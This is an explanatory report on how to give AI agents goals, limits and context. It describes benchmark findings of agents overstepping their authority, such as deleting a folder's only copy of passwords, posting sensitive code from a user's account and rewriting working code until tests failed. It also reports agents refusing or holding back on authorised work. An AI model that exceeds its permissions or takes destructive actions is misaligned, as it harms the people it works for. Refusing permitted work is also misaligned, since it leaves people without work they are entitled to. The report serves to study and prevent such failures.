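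Developers were poor at predicting which requirements they needed to state. Of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts, the models met 65.2 per cent without being told. After model updates, however, satisfaction fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o's August 2024 version, for example, was 48 per cent less likely than its May version to write text that readers could skim. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may meet more unstated requirements. It also tested written answers, which a developer can read and discard, whereas an agent that misses a requirement may act before anybody notices.

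In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents' actions with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 tasks in releasing and running software, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. They based the tasks on documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools. For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, which varied only in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. Five combinations of model and harness worked without asking for approval, and a program then compared the system before and after. It counted an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

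Agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, depending on the combination. In the runs where they acted, the range was 55.8 to 67.8 per cent. Missing information about the object did the most harm, and vague wording about the action did less. The share of the agents' actions that were correct and within bounds fell from 67.9 per cent when the instruction named the exact object to 8.6 per cent when the description was vaguest. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since an agent that picks among several matching objects can be right only by luck. But the agents could have held back, and they still acted in 59.5 per cent of runs with the vaguest descriptions, compared with 70.9 per cent when they knew the exact object.

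The agents were also hardly more careful when a mistake could do widespread damage, acting in 64.0 per cent of those runs and 65.5 per cent of the others. Whether they asked a question depended on the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7 per cent of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5 per cent when it ran in Claude Code. One OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's harness as in another. Ji and colleagues used simulated systems without the approvals and background knowledge of a real workplace, so their figures don't predict how often accidents happen there.

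In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of telling an agent what it may touch. One of their tasks asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords. Their benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Each scenario comes in two versions that differ only in whether the prompt includes a block stating the permitted scope. On paired scenarios, Claude Code took unauthorised actions in none of the runs with the block and in 17.1 per cent of those without it. Removing the block raised the rate of unauthorised actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for each model they ran in several products.

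Qu and colleagues treat this as a measurement problem, because an agent given its permitted scope in writing no longer needs to infer it. For the shop's owner, it means a few sentences can prevent a lot of damage, if she knows which ones to write. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a similar contrast with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. When an instruction left their permission unclear, ten models chose to act in 20.2 to 58.8 per cent of the cases where most human annotators would have stopped. That range is rough, because there were only three annotators and they often disagreed. On separate cases with explicit written rules, the three models tested chose correctly almost every time.

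### Why writing more is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that the owner should simply write more, and she should indeed name the exact site, folder and files. But a longer description of the outcome also changes where the agent looks for savings. Suppose she starts with "every page loads in under two seconds" and adds one criterion at a time:

| Criterion she adds | Question it settles | What may get worse |
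|---|---|---|
| "Measured on a mid-range phone" | Which device counts? | Pages on desktop computers |
| "A page has loaded when its main photo is visible" | When does the clock stop? | Whatever loads after the photo, such as the menu of sizes |
| "Photos must be at least 800 pixels wide" | How small may the photos be? | Sharpness, because stronger compression leaves the width unchanged |
| "Keep every customer review" | May the agent remove reviews? | Videos and size guides, which no criterion mentions |

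A page can load only so much in two seconds. Each item the owner protects leaves the agent fewer ways to save time, so it has more reason to cut something she hasn't listed. A good agent may leave the size guides alone anyway, but it would be guessing what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same effect in work on pay by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Teachers paid according to test scores spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore produce better teaching, even though the school could measure the scores. It can likewise be better to reward an agent less for an easily measured result, or not at all, when other important results are hard to measure. Under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete list of attributes also provably sacrifices the ones left out.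 Long lists have another drawback, because models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows.

The owner can add a general condition, such as "nothing else that customers use should get worse". This covers the size guides and many other things she would never have listed. But it is hard to test and depends on the agent's judgement about what customers use, so she still needs specific criteria for anything she must keep.

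### Finding the omissions that matter

Nobody can close every gap, so the owner should look for those where a wrong guess is both likely and costly. The research above suggests a procedure:

1. Try to turn the stated outcome into a test. Whenever she has to invent a number or a definition, she has found a gap. "Every page" might or might not include search results, for example.
2. Check that each description fits only one object. "The old images" could mean last season's photos or the uncompressed originals. This is worth doing early, since vague objects caused the most oversteps in UnderSpecBench.
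3. Imagine that the test has passed and she is unhappy with the site. She then lists what could have gone wrong, and can ask a language model for more ideas, as Yang and colleagues did. They also collected requirements from existing prompts and from the mistakes of smaller models, then had people choose the important ones.
4. Look for conditions that apply only sometimes, since models rarely guess them. A product page may need a legal notice only when the item is on sale, and the agent may never open such a page during its tests.
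5. Have several agents try the task on a few copied pages, and compare the results. If one removes the videos and another keeps them, the instructions haven't settled the question.
6. Decide what to do about each gap. She should state the requirement if a wrong guess would be expensive or hard to undo, or if the trial agents disagreed. If they all met it without being told, she can leave it out of the instructions but keep checking it.

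The trial agents may all miss the same thing, so their agreement doesn't prove that the instructions are complete. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, looked for requirements that were missing from the instructions and that most otherwise successful models skipped. It found at least one in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, even though the benchmark's creators had reviewed their own instructions. The owner therefore has to compare the trial pages with what she wants as well as with each other. If every agent has left out the videos, the instructions are probably at fault.

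Leaving out requirements that models already meet without being told can improve the results. Yang and colleagues built a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, it cut the prompts' length by 41 to 45 per cent and raised average accuracy across all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8 per cent. The best subset depends on the model, so the owner should keep the full list and repeat the checks whenever the model changes.

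Gaps matter more when the shop moves from one agent to 200, because different agents may fill the same gap in different ways. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had trouble with vague instructions when it set a large group of agents to build a web browser. A trial on a few pages costs little compared with 200 agents redoing their work. After such a trial, the shop's owner might state the outcome like this:

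> On a mid-range phone, every page customers can reach, including search results, shows its main photo and working buttons within two seconds in at least four of five loads. Photos look as sharp as they do now, and reviews, videos and size guides stay. Nothing else that customers use should get worse. If you can't get every page under two seconds, start with the most visited pages.

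## Setting limits and deciding when the agent must ask

The web shop owner's instructions now tell the agent what counts as a fast page, but not what it may use up or put at risk to achieve that. For example, installing an improvement might take the shop offline for a while. The owner can set a maximum number of minutes offline, or she can count each minute against the agent's result. The two methods often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones when the agent finds a plan she didn't expect.

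### A limit compared with a penalty

In a constrained decision problem, the agent picks the plan with the highest reward among those whose cost is no more than a limit d:

maximise reward(plan) subject to cost(plan) ≤ d

The penalty form drops the limit and subtracts the cost from the reward. A number λ (lambda) sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels:

maximise reward(plan) − λ × cost(plan)

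Suppose the reward is the time saved on an average page, in tenths of a second, the cost is the number of minutes offline, and the limit is one minute. The agent finds three plans. Plan A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, plan B has 8 and 1, and plan C has 5 and 0. The limit excludes A, and the agent chooses B over C because B has the higher reward. The penalty also selects B if λ is between 1 and 3, because B's score of 8 − λ is then higher than A's 10 − 3λ and C's 5. An owner who set λ at 2 would see the agent choose B every time, and could reasonably think the penalty worked as well as a limit.

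She then switches to a more capable agent. It discovers plan D, which moves the site to new software, saves three full seconds per page and takes the shop offline for five minutes (reward 30, cost 5). For B to score higher than D, 8 − λ must exceed 30 − 5λ, which requires λ to be above 5.5. But C already beats B once λ is above 3, so no value of λ selects B any more:

| Plan | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 6 |
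|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 8.5 | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 30 | 5 | 27.5 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

D has the highest score at every λ below 5, and C at every λ above 5. With λ still at 2, the new agent takes the shop offline for five minutes, even though the owner hasn't changed her instructions. With the limit in place, it would still choose B.

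The penalty fails here because a mixture of C and D beats B. If the agent does the same job for five similar shops, it can use D for one and C for the other four. The average time offline is one minute, the same as with B, and the average reward is (30 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 10, compared with B's 8. No penalty can make the agent choose a plan that such a mixture beats. A limit on the average time offline would not help either, because the mixture satisfies it while one shop is offline for five minutes.

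Whether that matters depends on the harm. If one person owns all five shops and loses the same sales for every minute offline, five minutes in one shop cost her as much as one minute in each, so a limit on the average suits her. But if customers' baskets expire after one minute offline, customers of the fifth shop lose theirs, and uninterrupted service in the other four doesn't help them. A limit must apply to every run when care in other runs can't make up for a breach, as with deleted records, wrong charges to customers and broken laws.

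Strict limits have drawbacks too. They may rule out every plan, in which case the agent should report this instead of choosing the plan that breaks them least. The agent can't be sure beforehand that an installation will take less than a minute, so a timer that cancels it after 50 seconds and restores the old version is safer than an estimate. A limit also gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. Penalties suit costs that the owner would trade for speed, such as spending within the $2,000 she has already allowed.

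### Limits in the prompt and limits in the harness

An agent built on a language model doesn't carry out either calculation exactly. It reads a limit as one sentence among many and usually complies. If it follows each of 20 rules in 98 per cent of runs, and its lapses are independent, it will follow all 20 in only about 67 per cent of runs (0.98²⁰).

Measured results can be much worse, because rules interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models that wrote Python code under style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a maximum line length 99 and 97 per cent of the time when that was the only rule. When the prompt added five other rules, the rates fell to 20 and 2 per cent. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that conflict between instructions is an important reason for such declines. The shop's owner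 creates such a conflict if she asks for sharp photos and very small files.

IFScale, a benchmark that Jaroslawicz and others published in 2025, used far more rules. It gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules at once, each requiring a particular keyword in the answer. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models' performance stayed stable up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. An owner who tests her instructions with ten rules therefore can't assume that the agent will handle 200.

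Newer models may well handle longer lists, but compliance can also fall as instructions get longer and conversations go on. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions written for agents and found that every model's success rate was close to zero when the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes SEQUOR, a test in which models had to respect a user's constraints throughout a 50-turn conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent between the first turn and the last with a single constraint, and by more than 38 per cent with several. An agent that works for hours may have the same trouble with limits it read at the start. *Instruction Capacity* also reports that repeating the instruction at the end of a crowded prompt often brought compliance back to 90 to 100 per cent. A harness could repeat the owner's limits before each stage of the work, although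 that result comes from crowded prompts, not long conversations.

So written limits work best when they are few and clear, like Qu and colleagues' short block of permitted scope.

The other option is to enforce a limit outside the model, by withholding a permission or running an automatic check before each action. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that the instruction "always ask before deleting" is not equivalent to a gate that blocks deletions until a person approves them, because the model can ignore the instruction. In Muruaga's system, every action goes through a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks whether the agent has permission, whether the action would exceed a budget, and whether it would complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions. For example, reading customer records and sending email may each be harmless, but an agent that does both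 could leak the records. If the gateway can't verify the authority for an action, it refuses the action.

Enforcement prevents agents from completing some useful work. Muruaga tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings, each combining an ordinary task, such as banking or office work, with an attempted attack. The gateway reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve actions that needed approval. With approvals, the completion rate for travel bookings returned to its original level, but the rate for banking tasks was still 10 points lower.

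The gateway also recognises actions only by broad type. In tests with an agent under an attacker's control, it blocked most harmful actions, but 18 succeeded. In 14 of these, the harmful action was of the same type as one the task required. The shop's agent could make a similar mistake without any attacker, because permission to edit page templates includes the template that displays the price. The owner therefore needs different kinds of enforcement for different limits:

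| The owner's limit | How she can enforce it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No publishing to the live site | The agent has no publishing password | The agent finds the password in a settings file |
| Spend no more than $2,000 | A prepaid card holds $2,000 | A subscription sends its bill later |
| Prices stay the same | A program compares displayed prices with the price list and undoes any edit that changes one | The program doesn't open every page |
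| Nothing else that customers use gets worse | She can only write it down and try the site herself | She doesn't notice a broken feature |

She should mention the enforced limits in the instructions as well, so that the agent doesn't take the missing password for a fault.

### The delegation envelope

Permissions sort actions into allowed and forbidden. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, add a third response for actions close to the line. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that the principal has authorised in advance. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside it, the agent passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it, or does nothing. An action is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions:

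- It fits the task as the principal defined it.
- It rests on information that the agent may rely on.
- It follows a permitted method.
- The agent has the authority to take it.

Armesto and Kolb describe an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and flight availability less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it can reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It asks about a fare increase close to the cap, and it can't buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval. If it relied on last year's travel policy to find a cheaper flight, it would break the requirement to use the current one, even if the flight suited the traveller perfectly.

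An agent often can't be certain that all four conditions hold. Armesto and Kolb therefore let it act only when its confidence is high enough for the severity of the action:

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(severity)

The threshold α never falls as severity rises. Suppose the shop's agent is 95 per cent sure that it may remove a folder of old photos. If the threshold is 90 per cent for moving files to a backup and 99.9 per cent for deleting them permanently, the agent can move the folder but has to ask before deleting it.

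Authorising each action separately is not enough. A company may let the same employee draft payments and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment. The envelope therefore also needs rules about sequences of actions. Armesto and Kolb offer all this as a framework and have not tested it on agents, but the shop's owner can use it to word her limits:

> You don't need to ask before you edit templates, images or server settings on the test copy, or spend up to $200 on any one item within the total of $2,000. Ask me before you buy anything that costs more, or remove a script whose purpose you can't work out. Don't publish, open the pricing system, or contact customers or suppliers. If one of these seems necessary, stop and tell me why.

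An agent may also have more permissions than its current job needs. The shop's agent might still have access to the order records because it helped with the accounts last month. Muruaga's system handles this with intent binding. Before the session starts, the person who sets the task declares its objective, the files and systems it involves, the types of action it requires and anything the agent must not touch. The gateway checks each action against this declaration. Depending on the setting, it either refuses actions that don't fit or allows them and records the deviation.

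The agent cannot write or change the declaration, and the declaration can't give it access to files or types of action it didn't already have. A declaration for the speed task would block access to the order records for that session. But a declaration can permit a combination of two actions that the gateway would normally block, if the task needs both.

Sometimes the task changes during the run. The shop's agent might find that the supplier's server is the bottleneck and start copying the supplier's entire catalogue. This still serves the goal, but the owner never considered it when she set the agent's permissions. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes that the surrounding system decide again what to permit whenever the task changes materially, instead of leaving the decision to an agent that is trying to finish the task.

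### OpenAI's default rules

An agent also has default rules from the company that trained its model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that the context can override. Web pages, files and tool results have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. A line in a server log that reads "delete all old images" therefore doesn't give the shop's agent permission to delete them.

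When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one counts, which can surprise the owner. If she writes "leave the blog alone" on Monday and "speed up every page" on Tuesday, the agent has to work out whether she has changed her mind about the blog. OpenAI wants the model to assume that earlier context still applies when this is plausible, but she can remove the doubt by repeating the four-word exception on Tuesday.

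The part of the *Model Spec* that ranks instructions also sets boundaries for autonomous actions and emphasises avoiding unintended consequences. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects.

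OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to the rules on autonomous action, though they include some unspecified small edits. The owner has good reason to set her own thresholds, because the rules are too general to settle whether $200 is a small purchase for her shop. OpenAI also acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its models did not yet fully behave as the document describes.

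### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents stay within their authority when nothing prevents them from exceeding it. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done more than its principal authorised. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions went beyond the instruction. They then varied the setting, the consequences and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks. In one task, the user wants to know the cause of a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

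Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, each at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. The lowest and highest rates both came from OpenAI's harness at high effort, with 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3. Completing the task was no sign that an agent had stayed within its authority, since the rate among completed runs was almost the same, at 19.1 per cent.

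More reasoning barely changed the overall violation rate, which was 19.3 per cent of runs at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. For some models, the rate depended on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5 per cent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's. In matched tasks, pressures that arise in normal work led to more violations (23.5 per cent) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's environment (17.6 per cent), so an owner who guards only against attackers will miss many violations.

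Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. This doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked more on tasks where the boundary was easier to see. The simulated user was also always available and was told to refuse any proposal outside the agent's authority. A real owner may be asleep, or may approve a request without reading it.

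All the tasks derive from known failures, so agents are more likely to exceed their authority in them than in everyday work, and the 19.2 per cent rate can't be carried over. But the benchmark misses any violations that the researchers hadn't listed in advance. Each run also had a five-minute deadline, which is too short to show whether an agent loses track of its limits after several hours. The comparisons between conditions are more useful to the owner than the overall rate.

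### Judging when to ask and actually asking

DelegationBench looks more closely at the decision to ask. Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They include 48 matched pairs, whose two scenarios are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, or who would see the result. In one pair, the model considers the same calendar change in both scenarios, but the user has asked it to move a meeting in one and only to look for conflicts in the other.

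All ten models chose to act less often when the user had not requested the action, by 78.3 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 16.7 to 63.3 points, and higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result had little effect on any model's choices. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else. Still, they agree with Ji and colleagues' finding that agents were hardly more careful when a mistake could do widespread damage. The owner should name irreversible actions in her limits, since the agent may not treat them as special.

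Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to ask when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but asked the user in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0 to 6.7 per cent. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. In the second, for example, the model had to come up with the action itself, and the task didn't mention permission. An owner can't rely on an agent's answer if she asks it beforehand whether it would check with her before deleting a file.

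Explicit written rules worked much better. The three models tested with them scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. They also made the right decision at all 17 points tested in simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, where they could use tools. These tests gave the models a relevant rule and a short task, whereas the benchmarks that found sharp declines had many rules or long conversations. "Ask me before you delete anything" is a good rule for the first hour of work on a few pages, but the owner should also enforce it if the agent will run overnight.

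### What a question costs

Asking has a cost too. A question takes the owner's time, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. If a question costs c, a wrong action would cost L, and the agent's probability of being right is p, then acting without asking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < c, or p > 1 − c/L

If each question costs $5 and a mistake on the test copy would cost $20 to fix, the agent should act whenever it is more than 75 per cent sure. If a mistake would destroy photos worth $5,000, it should be more than 99.9 per cent sure before acting. This is one way to set the rising threshold in Armesto and Kolb's envelope, but it depends on the agent knowing how likely it is to be wrong.

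It also assumes the owner catches every mistake she is asked about. If she catches only half, a question prevents half as much loss, and in the $20 case the agent should act when it is more than 50 per cent sure. An owner who gets 40 questions a day may stop reading them carefully, and the one about the $5,000 photos will look much like the other 39. For actions like that, a backup or a blocked permission protects her better than another question.

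Agents also hold back when they should act. In DelegationBench, models did so in 19.4 to 29.0 per cent of the cases where most annotators would have acted. Pochampally also cites AgentBoundary, another benchmark from 2026, in which models blocked unauthorised actions well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. With 200 agents, even sensible questions become too many. If each agent asks two and each answer takes three minutes, the owner needs 20 hours to answer them all.

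She can cut this down by answering types of questions instead of individual ones. Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every action. When several agents ask whether they may remove the same old tracking script, she can add the answer to the instructions for all of them. Agents can also work on other pages while they wait, or fully prepare an action so she only has to approve it.

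The wording of a question also affects whether the agent acts on the answer. In DelegationBench, the agent acted on a plain "yes" in 97.5 per cent of cases when the question simply asked for permission, but in only 33.3 per cent when the question asked about timing. "May I delete these 12 files?" gets a usable answer faster than "What would you like me to do about the old files, and when?" Sometimes the agent needs only a fact, such as which of two price lists is current. The owner can supply many of these facts before the work begins.

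## Giving agents the purpose and the facts they need

A fact can change what an agent does without ordering it to do anything. The web shop's owner could leave her goal and limits exactly as they are and still get different work by adding one sentence:

| The owner adds | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| "We stop selling the winter range on Friday." | Leave the 400 winter pages as they are |
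| "We stopped storing ready-made pages in May because customers saw old prices." | Solve the price problem before it stores pages again |
| "Product pages matter more to me than the blog." | Spend the money on product pages first |
| "Customers on phones give up before they reach the checkout." | Time the whole path from product page to checkout on a phone |

If she had written only "skip the winter pages", the agent would do the same thing this week. But if she later decided to sell the range until spring, it would still skip those pages. An agent that knew the reason could see that the range was still on sale and ask her about it.

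Purpose matters most when the task doesn't go as planned. Suppose the budget runs out while 300 pages are still slow. "Get every page to load in under two seconds" gives the agent no way to choose which 300 to leave. The owner could have added:

> I want this because customers on phones give up before they reach the checkout.

The agent would then leave old blog posts slow and spend what it has on product pages. But she might have had another reason:

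> I want this because I am selling the shop in March, and the buyer will run the speed test on every page.

Now a slow blog post counts as much as a slow product page, so the agent should fix whichever pages are cheapest to fix.

The purpose behind a stated task is the owner's intent. An agent that knows this intent can decide what to do when the task as worded no longer fits the situation, but it doesn't gain any authority. For example, an agent that knows the owner wants more phone customers to buy could work out that lower prices would help, but it still isn't allowed to change prices.

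### Mission command

Armies have the longest written record of directing people by intent. An order under mission command states the purpose, the task, the forces available and limits such as a deadline or a boundary, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that enemy tanks can't cross the river. If the tanks start crossing at a ford two miles upstream, holding the bridge no longer serves the purpose, and the company's commander should act on that without waiting for new orders.

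The approach developed in the Prussian army in the nineteenth century. Reformers wanted officers to think for themselves, and a cabinet order of 1858 warned superiors against intervening too early. Opponents feared that so much freedom would destroy discipline, and they wanted uniform procedures. The army accepted the principle in its field regulations of 1888, but the dispute went on until the drill regulations of 1906. The US Army added "commander's intent" to its main field manual in 1982.

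Historians doubt that German officers practised mission command as consistently as its admirers believe. At Königgrätz in 1866, a Prussian victory that some accounts credit to mission command, Prince Frederick Charles attacked too early on his own initiative and might have lost if a second Prussian army had arrived an hour later. The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that junior commanders rarely acted independently. Better communications allowed their superiors to supervise them closely, and a 1944 training document put departures from orders at about 5 per cent.

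### Whether subordinates understand the purpose

Lawrence Shattuck, an officer who taught at the US Military Academy, tested how well stated intent works in practice. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), he describes an exercise with four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade's order to defend a sector and prepare a counterattack, and had a week to write his own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs.

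Shattuck next gave each company commander two situation reports. In one, the company could not complete its own mission but could still serve the battalion's larger objective. In the other, the company had finished its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to decide what to do in both situations. Each battalion commander had already explained what he would expect his company commanders to do, and he then judged their decisions.

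Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions (53 per cent). Shattuck counted only 11 (34 per cent) as real matches with the expected decision. Three of the other six matched it by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. The remaining three differed substantially from the expected decision, but the battalion commander accepted them because the reasoning was roughly right.

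The officers had worked together for between one week and 21 months, and the results showed no link between that time and the number of matches. Company commanders who matched their superior's intent referred to his statement, while those who didn't generally ignored it. Some pairs of officers also disagreed about what a military term meant.

The sample is small, and the study can't measure how much statements of intent help because every battalion had one. But it shows that trained officers can study an order for a week and still misjudge what their superior wants.

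Longer statements may not solve this. Shattuck quotes one in which a brigade commander mostly tells each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied that if the battalion got its part wrong, another unit would not be able to get through. Shattuck considered this reply arguably the clearer statement of intent.

The shop's owner can use Shattuck's procedure before a long run. She thinks of two surprises, writes down what she would want in each, and then asks the agent what it would do. For example, every page might be fast with $900 left over. If she would want the agent to stop there but it proposes to redesign the home page, her instructions need another sentence. As Pochampally's tests showed, a good answer means only that the agent has understood her, not that it will act accordingly.

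### A million lines of code and a short map

OpenAI had to give agents far more information in the project that preceded Symphony. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team built a software product without writing any code by hand. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and grew from three engineers to seven. After five months, Codex had produced about a million lines of code through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long, but nobody built a handwritten version for comparison.

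Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to missing tools and structure, not to the model's ability. One of the team's goals, much like the web shop's, was that no operation in four important user journeys should take more than two seconds. Agents could work toward this goal once the team gave them the logs and timings of the running application.

The team began by putting its guidance into one large AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read at the start of each session. Lopopolo gives four reasons why this failed:

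- The file took up space in the model's limited working memory and crowded out the task and the code.
- It presented so much as important that agents couldn't tell what mattered.
- Its rules went out of date, and people stopped maintaining it.
- Programs couldn't easily check one long text for gaps or outdated passages.

The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents, pointing to separate documents on subjects such as design, security and current plans. Engineers also had to write down decisions they had made in chat, since an agent can't use what it can't read. Programs check that the documents are current and link to each other, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

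The team turned some rules into automatic checks. For example, code in one layer of the product may depend only on certain other layers, and a program rejects any change that breaks this rule. The error message explains how to fix the problem, so the agent gets the information when it needs it. The team left other choices to the agents. They must validate incoming data, for instance, but can choose which library to use.

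This is OpenAI's account of its own product. The team changed its documents, tools and checks over the same months, so nobody can tell how much the short map contributed.

### Independent tests of instruction files

Researchers outside OpenAI have found smaller benefits from instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four coding agents on 438 programming tasks. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 per cent on one set of tasks and 2 per cent on the other, but these differences could easily be chance. The files also raised the cost by 20 and 23 per cent. Files written by the projects' own developers, available for 138 of the tasks, raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19 per cent.

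The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when it didn't. But descriptions of how a project was organised, which most of the developers' files contained, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only instructions that agents need and can't find in the project.

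Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They gave Codex 124 small tasks from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time was 29 per cent lower and the median output length was 17 per cent lower. They did not test whether the code was correct, but they checked 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

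In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested an arrangement similar to OpenAI's map. Claude Code and Codex worked with no context file, with the full file, or with separate pages that they could open when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3, 55.6 and 55.6 per cent of its runs under these conditions, and Codex passed 58.8, 56.9 and 52.9 per cent. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study had only slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 30 percentage points. Khatri also examined runs that almost passed and found that the agents lacked skill, not information. In one, the agent built the right feature but introduced a bug.

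One fact did seem to change how an agent worked. A project's file included a warning that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with the full file and 1.67 times with the separate page. It finished about 24 per cent sooner with either form of the warning. These results come from only five tasks, Khatri noticed the effect after the experiment, and Codex was no faster. Still, the warning is a good example of information that steers an agent without forbidding anything.

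A pointer to another document helps only if the agent opens it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. A fact that every task depends on should therefore go in the short file itself.

Length alone may do less harm than OpenAI's experience suggests. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the agent had to begin every function with a particular comment. Compliance did not change detectably when the file grew from 25 to 500 lines, when the rule moved to another position, or when a second file contradicted it. But the sessions tested only one simple rule among filler text. A file with hundreds of demands is harder to follow, as the tests with many simultaneous rules showed.

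### When the facts go out of date

Lopopolo's complaint about outdated rules has much stronger support. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, a file might specify Python's print command for progress messages when every module used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and 90.1 per cent of their choices followed the outdated file.

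Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed. Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn in training to rank below instructions.

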